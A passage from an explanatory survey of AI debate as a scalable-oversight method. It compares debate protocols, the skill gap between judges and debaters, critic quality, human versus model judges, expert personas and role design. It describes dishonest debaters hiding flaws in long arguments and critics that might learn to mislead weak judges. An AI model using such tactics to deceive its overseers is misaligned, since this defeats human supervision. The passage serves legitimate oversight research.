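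When K is fixed, the number of human answers stays constant however long the argument gets, but at K = 1 the formula in the published protocol requires roughly 20 million answers to the disputed question. The formula's constants were presumably chosen to suit the proof rather than practical use, but they leave the theorem far from a usable procedure.

The most serious limit is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that a person can check may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. For a large change to a payment system, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

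### Prover-estimator debate

The second proposal, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), goes back to splitting claims into subclaims but gives Bob an easier job. He only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice states whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is.
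2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Those estimates imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split. If it has moved in the direction she predicted, she gains the difference on average. If it has moved the other way, she loses it. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
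5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from the second step. In the last round, a human answer takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

Suppose Bob estimates a 60% chance that the payment code blocks a second click. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into three tests. She gains 0.25 if Bob's estimates for the tests imply 85%, and loses 0.10 if they imply 50%. The protocol multiplies these amounts by a weight that grows in later rounds.

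Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob can say that each has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. If Alice then picks one for people to judge and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten. On average, she gains nothing from the false argument, even though Bob hasn't found its flaw.

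The growing weights protect an honest Alice. A dishonest Bob could start with a badly wrong estimate and then move back towards the truth in small steps, losing a little each time. Because later rounds count for more, the round in which Alice finally catches him outweighs her earlier losses.

#### When the guarantee holds

An honest Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to bring their share down to half, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 essential steps, a 1% chance of error in each could make the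 conclusion wrong every time if the errors never coincide, so ρ is 100.

Bob's protection doesn't require stability. If the only argument for a true claim is fragile, the protocol rejects the claim, because it has no way to separate a fragile argument from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. They suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

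Stability also determines how much training the debaters need. If Bob chose at random among five subclaims in each of five rounds, he would find a single hidden flaw in about one of every 3,125 (5⁵) debates. Under the new protocol, the number of debates needed grows as ρ⁵, which is 32 if ρ is 2.

Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the theorem's bound on the extra computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the two sides stay comparable only when Alice makes a few subclaims at a time. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it uses the correct answers, so a real Bob would have to learn the strategy in training. The guarantee applies to average rewards over many questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong.

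A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The paper includes no experiments with language models, so whether training would find these strategies is still unknown.

#### Removing the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. They prove that a judge can sometimes check a single model instead. This works, for example, when the conclusion would still hold if a small share ε of the human answers were wrong. The judge can then spot-check a few answers, and the number of checks grows in proportion to 1/ε.

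This removes the problem of balance but still doesn't cover fragile conclusions. A contract whose meaning depends on one comma would fail the condition, since a spot check would probably miss the comma.

### Teams of unequal strength

A skill gap between the debaters makes the verdict less reliable in judged debate, but it can help in peer debate, where the goal is a correct joint answer and a strong member may supply it.

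*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested this with logic puzzles. In each puzzle, several characters make statements about one another. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The agents have to work out who is who. Teams of three agents first answered separately, then discussed one character at a time and revised their answers.

Teams of strong models did better than teams of weak ones at every level of difficulty, and three different strong models did slightly better than three copies of one. Extra rounds, a different order of discussion and visible confidence scores made little difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that a team's strongest member sets the upper limit on its performance.

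The discussions did seem to help individual agents. Their average accuracy rose from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four characters, and from 22.7% to 44.9% on puzzles with eight. But the discussions also gave every agent another chance to think about each character. The experiments don't include a lone agent that reviews the puzzle in the same way, so some of the gain may have come from the extra thinking.

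Strong and weak models differed most when the majority was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while in one of its teams the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. A strong agent therefore can't count on weaker agents that outnumber it to recognise a good argument. Larger teams were more accurate, but Wu and colleagues enlarged the team by adding their strongest agent, so the improvement may be due more to that agent's ability than to the number of agents.

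#### Does a confident weak member do harm?

One team was set up to test whether a weak but confident agent makes the others perform worse. Its weakest member reported more confidence than the other two, and the team did worse than a more balanced one. However, both teams included the same weak model, and their other two members differed. The agents also couldn't see one another's confidence scores in this comparison. The result is therefore poor evidence that the weak agent's confidence caused the worse performance.

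Earlier evidence makes a stronger case that a weak member can harm the group. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer more often when it came with a plausible explanation, and Wynn and colleagues found that accuracy can fall even when stronger models are in the majority. A weak member is most likely to lower accuracy when it argues well for a mistake the others can't easily check, or when enough of them already share the mistake.

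#### What a different honest peer adds

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) studied how agents revise their answers when a model from another family replaces one of them. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B working on hard maths problems changed their answers in the first round only 12.3% of the time, and 89% of those changes ended in a wrong answer. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one copy, the rate rose to 42.2%, and only 35% of the changes ended in a wrong answer. The mixed group's accuracy after the last round was 71%, compared with 42% for the three copies.

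The agents made slightly more harmful changes, even though the harmful share of all changes fell from 89% to 35%. Changes to a wrong answer rose from 11.0% to 14.8% of all first-round responses, while changes to the right answer rose from 1.3% to 27.3%. The new member helped by giving the others many more good reasons to change, but it didn't make them more careful about bad ones.

The effect was smaller in other teams. Adding gpt-oss-120b to a GPT-4.1 team lowered the share of changes that ended in a wrong answer from 73.6% to 58.8%. In a team of very small models working on school maths, a model from another family lowered it from 84.0% to 74.9%. These comparisons change the model's family and its ability together. The replacement experiments described earlier suggest that ability matters more, since a less accurate replacement brought almost no gain.

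### Measuring domination

A designer may want to know whether one agent is leading a discussion without having the answers to check. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose a measure based on who moves towards whom. An agent earns influence whenever another agent moves closer to the position it held in the previous round. Each move counts for more if a model rates the reasoning behind it highly. If pₐ is agent a's share of all the influence and there are A agents, then

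asymmetry = 1 − H / log A, where H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

The result is 0 when influence is equal and 1 when one agent has all of it. For three agents with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.42.

To check their measure of evenly shared influence, Pitre and colleagues told one agent to dominate the debate. The score fell by 83%, while their other measures, such as how much agents responded to one another, fell by 26% to 34%. On 100 academic questions, evenly shared influence correlated with a correct final answer at 0.50 to 0.55, depending on the models. When the first majority was wrong, agents recovered the right answer in 74% of debates that scored well on the measures and 40% of those that scored badly.

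These correlations don't show that spreading influence evenly makes a group more accurate. The agents had complementary roles, such as skeptic and evidence reader, so each was supposed to have something to contribute. Accuracy also levelled off or fell at the highest scores on several measures. In the Llama team, a single well-informed member probably caused the improvement, and forcing equal influence could have discarded its corrections.

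The measure can also count agreement as influence. If two agents hold the same position and a third moves towards it, both get credit, even if only one of them persuaded the third or it changed its mind unaided. The measure is most useful alongside each agent's accuracy when working alone. An agent with most of the influence may be doing its job if it is right 80% of the time alone, but it needs a smaller part in the debate if it is right only 40% of the time.

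## How strong debaters should be relative to the judge

Evenly matched debaters can still be too weak or too strong for their judge. Debaters with no knowledge beyond the judge's have little to teach it, but if they are far more capable, the judge may not be able to tell a sound argument from a false one. A critic is most useful when it finds something the judge missed and can explain it in a way the judge can check. For the payment code, that might be the exact sequence of clicks that causes a double charge, which an expert may need an hour to find but the judge can trace in a minute.

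Checking an objection seems to be much easier than answering the question. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but a far stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques. That rate could overstate GPT-3.5 Turbo's skill as a judge, since a judge that always gives the same verdict will score well if that verdict is correct for most critiques.

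### Hidden texts and hard questions

In many early experiments, the judge's main disadvantage was that it couldn't read the source text. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared this with the disadvantage of being less capable than the debaters. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters on nine tasks, and four models of different strengths acted as judges.

When only the debaters could read the text, debate made every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than it was without help. Judges that read the text themselves did better still. When there was no hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, did not reliably help Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no advantage over it. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use what it read.

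Access to a hidden text is an unusually convenient advantage for debaters to have over a judge. The judge can understand a sentence quoted from a story without having read the rest, and a program can confirm that the quotation is real. A debate between chemists helps much less if the judge can't follow the chemistry.

### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues withheld no information from the judge. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Two copies of the stronger model acted as proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged whether the proposer's answer was correct. The critic was free to agree with the proposer. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the judge read only the same answer and the proposer's defence of it.

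Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which, like the Matthews correlation coefficient described earlier, is low for a judge that accepts nearly everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is how often the judge gave that verdict correctly, FP is how often it gave it incorrectly, and FN is how often it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

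Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 0.75. The F1 score is 130 / (130 + 20 + 5), or 0.84, for "correct" and 20 / (20 + 5 + 20), or 0.44, for "incorrect". Macro-F1, the mean of the two, is 0.64. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would have an accuracy of 0.70 and a macro-F1 of 0.41.

The table gives the change in macro-F1 when a critic joined, in hundredths of a point.

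| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
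| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash accepted a wrong answer on 18.3% of the puzzles when it read only the proposer's defence, and on 8.3% when it also read a critic's argument. It didn't reject more right answers as a result. Accepting wrong answers is the more important error to prevent in training, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat the mistake.

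The extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. When Elasky and colleagues gave the two Qwen judges a second independent consultant instead of a critic, the larger judge showed no reliable improvement and the smaller one scored 5.6 points lower.

### What the critic must know and the judge must do

How much better the debater is than the judge at solving the problems doesn't predict these results. In the table, the gap was 8.5 points for the large Qwen pairing, where the critic helped a lot, and 8.7 and 13.2 points for the two pairings where it didn't help.

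Elasky and colleagues found that a better predictor is how well each model classifies finished answers as right or wrong. The critic must do this better than the judge does when it sees only the answer. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the unaided judge, and in the small Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. Every debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but scoring 76% to 91% when checking answers, so that advantage alone is not enough.

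The judge must also check the objection instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' responses and record whether each judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the code or making up a test. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the successful pairings had done so in 78% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from between 61% and 67% to between 25% and 53%. Nobody compared Claude's labels with a human reader's, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a drop as large as gpt-oss's.

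In one of the programming problems, the judge made good use of a critic. The task was to build a tree, a branching network of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total. The proposer's code refused only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples in the problem statement and accepted the code. With a critic, the judge read why the limit was wrong and then tried a new case, three points with a total of 3. The code should have refused this total but built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected the code.

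The gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a simpler objection. A program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge replied that the code had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The critic had wrongly said that the program would print 0, but a judge that traced the program for that input would still have found the bug.

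#### When checking goes wrong

Telling a judge to check everything can make its verdicts worse. The original prompt for the Qwen judge told it to distrust the proposer's defence and verify the code independently. In one case, both debaters correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge reported a bug that the preceding line of code already prevented. A simpler prompt without these instructions raised the judge's score from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.85 in debate. This reduced the critic's contribution from 14.0 points to 7.3, and the lower figure is the safer estimate for this pairing. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly by causing more badly formatted verdicts, so no single prompt suits every judge.

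Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 experiments that asking judges to reason before giving a verdict tended to make no difference or do harm. They suggest that weak judges may have followed their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better arguments. Asking a judge to reason first is only useful if the judge can check the arguments correctly.

#### A stronger judge needs less help

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that was debating. With the original prompt, the new judge scored 0.81 in consultancy and 0.84 in debate. The critic's contribution shrank to 3.3 points because the new judge could find most of the errors without the critic.

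The debate score had hardly changed. In all three successful pairings, judges that read a critic's output scored within three points of the critic, so the critic's ability seems to have set a rough upper limit on the judges' scores. A designer who trusts the critic might as well use its verdict directly. A separate judge matters more when the critic may mislead it, for example because the critic is rewarded for winning. These critics had only been prompted, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judges would resist a critic that had learned to deceive them.

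The first critique provided nearly all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, judges that read only one critique gave the same verdict as judges that read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the large Qwen pairing, one critique cost about a third as much as the full debate. Allowing replies can still help during training, as it did with DeepMind's weakened judge.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Neither unsuccessful pairing met either condition, so the results can't show whether meeting just one would help. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and a program could mark all the answers.

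In judged debate, the critic must be better than its reader, but a model revising its own work may be able to use comments from a weaker critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40.0% of a set of competition maths problems criticised the answers of one that solved 71.7%, and the stronger model then reached 75.0%. The improvement is small, but it suggests that a good reader can use the helpful comments and ignore the rest.

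### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied the gap in strength between debater and judge across a wider range of models. It gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, then compared both with the model's general ability g, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' responses.

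They expected skill at a task to follow a line with a flat stretch at each end. Below some level g₁, a model is too weak to do the task at all. Above a higher level g₂, it has nothing left to learn. In between, its rating is

E = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

where E₁ is the rating at the bottom and α is how much each point of general ability adds.

On questions about common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat, probably because both debaters were equally strong, so a better liar also faced a better opponent. This fits the earlier finding that persuasive skill is safer when both sides have it. But on one of the other sets of questions, judges barely improved either.

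The paper's best-known figure for debate is a success rate of 51.7% when the system under supervision is 400 points above the first overseer. This estimate is barely better than guessing, because a judge that tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. It can't be compared directly with the rates of 9.4% to 13.5% for the three other games that Engels and colleagues tested, which a player acting at random almost never wins.

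The figure is also an estimate for a chain of supervision, calculated from the fitted lines, not the measured accuracy of a judge in a single debate. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. Two steps that each succeed 70% of the time succeed together only 49% of the time.

### When the judge is far behind

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested judges that were much weaker than the debaters. On their own, the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, correctly answered only 11% to 26% of the 620 questions, which required expert knowledge. Two stronger models had given different answers to each question, exactly one of which was right, so choosing between the two at random would be right half the time.

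The judges were right 49.2% of the time when the two experts debated, and 57.0% of the time when each expert explained its answer without replying to the other. Letting the experts reply to each other seems to have made the judges' task harder.

The judge's ability made a large difference on some questions. On graduate-level science, GPT-4o-mini judged 64% to 69% of debates correctly, while the weaker Gemma managed only 47% to 50%. On a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, Gemma did better, with 41% to 44% correct compared with 33% to 35% for GPT-4o-mini. On the third set of questions, GPT-4o-mini did better than Gemma with one pair of experts and worse with the other.

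Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative called disagreement resolution, in which the experts look for the exact point on which they differ and either may adopt the other's answer. Judges reached 62.1% with this method, higher than with debate, but stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

This doesn't solve the problem of supervision. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge almost always accepted their answer, so the judge was unlikely to correct a wrong answer they agreed on. Trusting the more accurate expert in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were. The method also assumes that the experts are honest, but people use debate partly because they may not be.

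### Human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models as judges of debates. The debates covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The human experiments collected 507 decisions.

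| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The paper's title is right about people but too broad about models, since one of them clearly improved. Most of the AI judges were far more accurate than the people, even when debate lowered their scores.

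The 16-point gain in the human result is weaker evidence than it looks. People in the debate group began below 50%, so some of them could have improved just by guessing again. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. But another group rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading debates. That gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it can't be due to a low starting point.

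Confidence was a useful guide to which human verdicts to trust. Across these two groups, 61.3% of the verdicts people gave after reading a debate were correct. Of the verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100, 75.0% were correct, but only 27.6% of all verdicts met that threshold.

#### Why people may have gained more

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. The judge models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the debaters gave them little new information.

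To make the models start out wrong, the researchers also told some of them to hold a false belief about the subject. In this condition, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to abandon it for a good enough reason. A model that kept the false belief may only have been following instructions.

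Carro and colleagues also tentatively propose that debate works best when the gap between judge and debater is moderate. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters and Gemma too far behind. But people benefited from debate, even though Carro and colleagues assume they were further behind than any of the models. The proposal makes more sense if gaps in knowledge are separated from gaps in the ability to follow an argument. The people didn't know the history of supersonic flight but could understand a short argument about it. Gemma had many of the facts, but the arguments seem to have misled it.

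If so, a designer can't predict whether a debate will work from a single measure of the gap in ability. Kenton and colleagues add in their 2026 paper that AI judges and debaters often have similar designs and training data. People supervising a system far beyond human ability might fail in ways that such experiments don't reveal.

#### Can several weak judges replace a strong one?

Carro and colleagues found that combining people's verdicts helped. When they weighted each vote by confidence, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the people did not improve accuracy further.

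AI judges benefited less, and increasing a panel from three models to seven brought no reliable gain. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges with the right answer often switched to a wrong majority's answer, and majorities that began right sometimes switched to a wrong one. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. These judges also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of personas helped.

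### Testing a critic and judge before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small set of labelled answers before relying on a debate. A fuller trial could go like this:

1. Collect answers from the proposer that the system will use, including plenty of wrong ones, and label each as right or wrong. A small set will reveal only a large gain. With 120 puzzles, the 95% intervals in the five-pair experiment were 17 to 20 points wide, while with almost 1,000 programming problems they were five to seven points wide.
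2. Ask the judge to classify every answer without help, and ask the critic separately whether it agrees with each one. Calculate macro-F1 for both. If the critic isn't clearly better, find another critic before testing a debate.
3. Show the judge each answer with one critique and see whether its score improves. Add replies only if they raise the score further.
4. Test whether the judge checks what it reads. Give it real objections to wrong answers and invented objections to right ones, written in the same style. Suppose that without help it rejects 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the objections raise these rates to 80% and 15%, the judge is telling good objections from bad ones. If they raise them to 80% and 50%, each rate has gone up by 40 points, and the judge is probably just deferring to the critic.
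5. Compare the result with the critic's own verdicts and with a stronger judge working alone. In the Qwen experiment, the stronger judge scored 0.81 without a critic, close to the weaker judge's 0.83 with one.

The results apply only to the models, prompts and kind of task in the trial. If the critic is still in training, the designer should repeat the fourth step regularly with the critic's latest objections.

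## Fitting roles to the subject of the task

Designers can easily reuse one pair of roles, such as an expert and a skeptic, for a maths problem, a contract and a suspicious email. Motger and colleagues found that designers have settled on a narrow pattern of debate mostly by convention, and that they apply it most often to general knowledge and reasoning. An exam question contains all the evidence needed to answer it, but the evidence for a decision at work may be in a database that neither agent can open, and a mistake in one direction may do far more harm than a mistake in the other.

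### Deriving roles from the possible errors

Four questions lead from a task to a pair of roles:

1. What does somebody have to decide?
2. Which mistake would be costly on each side?
3. What evidence would reveal each mistake?
4. Who could gather that evidence, and with what tools?

Suppose an accounts department receives an email that seems to come from a regular supplier and asks for payment into a new bank account. The decision is whether to release the email to the staff or hold it for checking.

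| Costly mistake | Evidence that would reveal it | What the role needs |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a fraudulent email | The sender's domain is a week old, or the link leads to an unrelated site | The email's headers, a domain lookup and a safe way to open links |
| Holding a genuine email | The invoice matches an open order, or the supplier announced the new account last month | Purchase records and past correspondence |

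One agent therefore uses the first set of tools to look for signs of fraud, and the other uses the second set to look for signs that the request is genuine. They should argue about whether the supplier asked for the change, rather than whether the email came from the supplier's address, because a thief who broke into the supplier's mailbox could send email from that address.

Answering the third question also shows which tools are worth using. Suppose 60% of fraudulent emails use urgent language, and so do 30% of genuine ones. Urgency then only doubles the odds of fraud. If 40% of fraudulent emails come from a newly registered domain but only 0.5% of genuine ones do, a new domain multiplies the odds by 80. A tool that looks up when the domain was registered is therefore more useful than a long argument about the email's tone.

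The costs of the mistakes belong in the judge's rule. If a fraud would lose L and a needless delay would cost D, the judge should hold the email when the probability of fraud is above

D / (D + L)

If the loss would be $20,000 and the delay would cost $200, the threshold is about 1%. The debaters don't need to know the threshold, and a debater told to be cautious might exaggerate weak evidence.

A generic expert and a generic skeptic would both read only the text of the email, and a well-written fraudulent email would contain few signs of fraud. The skeptic would attack whatever the expert said, so the expert's first answer would determine which of the two mistakes they looked for.

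In *Debate-Driven Multi-Agent LLMs for Phishing Email Detection*, Nguyen, Childress and Yin (2025) tested assigned positions with and without expert roles. One agent argued that an email was phishing, the other argued that it was legitimate, and a judge decided after two rounds. In their best arrangement, GPT-4 argued for phishing and judged, while LLaMA-2 argued for legitimacy. The researchers then told the first agent that it was a senior cybersecurity analyst and the second that it was an email forensics expert. Accuracy fell by 0.26 to 0.53 points on four collections of emails and rose by 0.17 on the fifth.

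All the scores were above 98%, so there was little room for improvement. The experiment also didn't compare the debate with a single model, so it doesn't show that the debate helped. One collection contained only phishing emails, so a system that labeled every email phishing would have scored 100% on it. But the result is what one would expect from roles that added a job title and no new evidence.

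The MultiPhishGuard system comes closer to the derived design. According to *PhishDebate* (2025), it has separate agents for an email's text, links and metadata, plus one that explains the result and one that plays the attacker.

### Does calling a model an expert add knowledge?

Telling a model that it is a forensics expert can't give it facts it lacks, such as when a domain was registered. The role could still help if it led the model to use relevant facts that it has but would otherwise leave unused. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas on factual questions and found none that made models significantly more accurate overall.

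Later results are more mixed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks, using short personas such as "expert in biology". Accuracy improved or did not change significantly on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when the persona named a specialty chosen for each question. When the specialty was very narrow, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on 11%.

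Adding persona details that should make no difference, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. A change in accuracy after adding an expert persona may therefore have little to do with expertise.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found clearer harm. On multiple-choice academic questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model without a persona correctly said that two dice total at least three in 35 of 36 cases, but with a maths persona it began by adding three and six to get nine outcomes.

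The same personas often improved writing and formatting, and longer descriptions helped more. On one test, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens habits from instruction training but interferes with recalling facts. This would also partly explain why personas generally reduced performance in the debates that *Beyond Symmetric Agents* studied.

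In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and another model rated the answers out of five. With the most carefully chosen roles, the rating for depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy from 4.05 to 4.01. The roles slightly improved answers to requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain on the stairs, but worsened explanations, such as how interest rates affect inflation. Answers with roles were also longer, which may account for some of their higher depth ratings.

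A designer can use a persona to set the tone of a letter to a patient, but shouldn't count on it to supply medical knowledge.

#### A persona compared with a file of sources

In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) separated the effect of a persona from the effect of documents. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 answered questions about four real experts. In four conditions, it had no persona, a one-line persona, a profile a model had written from memory, or a long file compiled from the expert's published work. In a fifth, it could search the same published pages by keyword.

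The agent answered all 20 questions about obscure statements with the profile, 15 to 17 with keyword search, and at most 10 without sources. The perfect score was almost guaranteed because Kassis wrote the questions from the pages that went into the profile. The comparison with keyword search is more useful, since search provided most of the benefit without anyone compiling a profile.

With the unsourced personas, the agent also misstated the expert's documented position in one to four of the 20 answers, an error it never made with no persona or with the sourced file. Playing a named person seems to have made the agent more likely to guess.

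None of the conditions visibly changed the agent's judgment. It found 94% to 97% of the problems planted in engineering tasks with or without a persona, which left almost no room for improvement. In another test, the agent opened the file unprompted in only five of 16 runs. A role that depends on a document should have the relevant passages in its prompt, or an instruction to look them up before arguing.

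### Giving roles their own documents

Qian's advice to give agents different information has some support from forecasting. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) used 250 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, each with up to 20 documents from before the outcome was known. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all read the most relevant half of the documents. A program divided the rest among them, so each copy also had documents the others lacked. The copies exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities, and then forecast again.

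Li and colleagues give a simple model of why this should help. Suppose an agent's error is a mixture of one part from shared documents, with weight ρ, and another from its private documents, with weight 1 − ρ. If the two parts are independent and equally variable, and private errors are unrelated between agents, the correlation between two agents' errors is

ρ² / [ρ² + (1 − ρ)²]

This is 1 when everything is shared, 0.94 when ρ is 0.8 and 0.5 when ρ is 0.5. Averaging forecasts cancels only the independent part of their errors, so the average is more accurate when the errors are less correlated. Real agents also share a base model, which makes their errors more alike than the formula predicts.

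The scores below are Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better. FutureX is a second set of 231 questions.

| Evidence | What the agents exchanged | Polymarket questions | FutureX questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | Arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| All shared | Arguments and cited documents | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
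| Partly private | Arguments and cited documents | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

Li and colleagues credit the private documents for the improvement, but the middle row only partly supports this. On the Polymarket questions, hiding the probabilities produced nearly all of the gain even though every agent read the same material, perhaps because it stopped the agents from copying one another's numbers. On FutureX, hiding the probabilities hardly helped, but splitting the documents did.

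Always forecasting the overall rate of "yes", with no debate, would have scored 0.1782 and 0.2290 on the two sets, better than the ordinary debate on both. Only the version with private documents beat this baseline on both sets.

The three agents had identical instructions and no sides, and dividing the documents randomly worked about as well as assigning them by relevance. Having each document read independently seems to have mattered more than which agent read it. In the phishing case, matching evidence to roles has another purpose, which is to ensure that some agent checks for each mistake. No experiment here compared a matched division with a random one in a debate between opposed roles.

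When the evidence is divided, agents may fail to mention facts that only they have, as they did on HiddenBench. Requiring a citation for each claim, and passing the cited document on with it, makes this less likely. Dividing the evidence also reduced the input to about 17,700 tokens per question, compared with 22,000 in the ordinary debate.

### Choosing a model for each role

When several base models are available, one may be better at building a case and another at finding faults. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, hold a trial for each role on each question before the debate starts:

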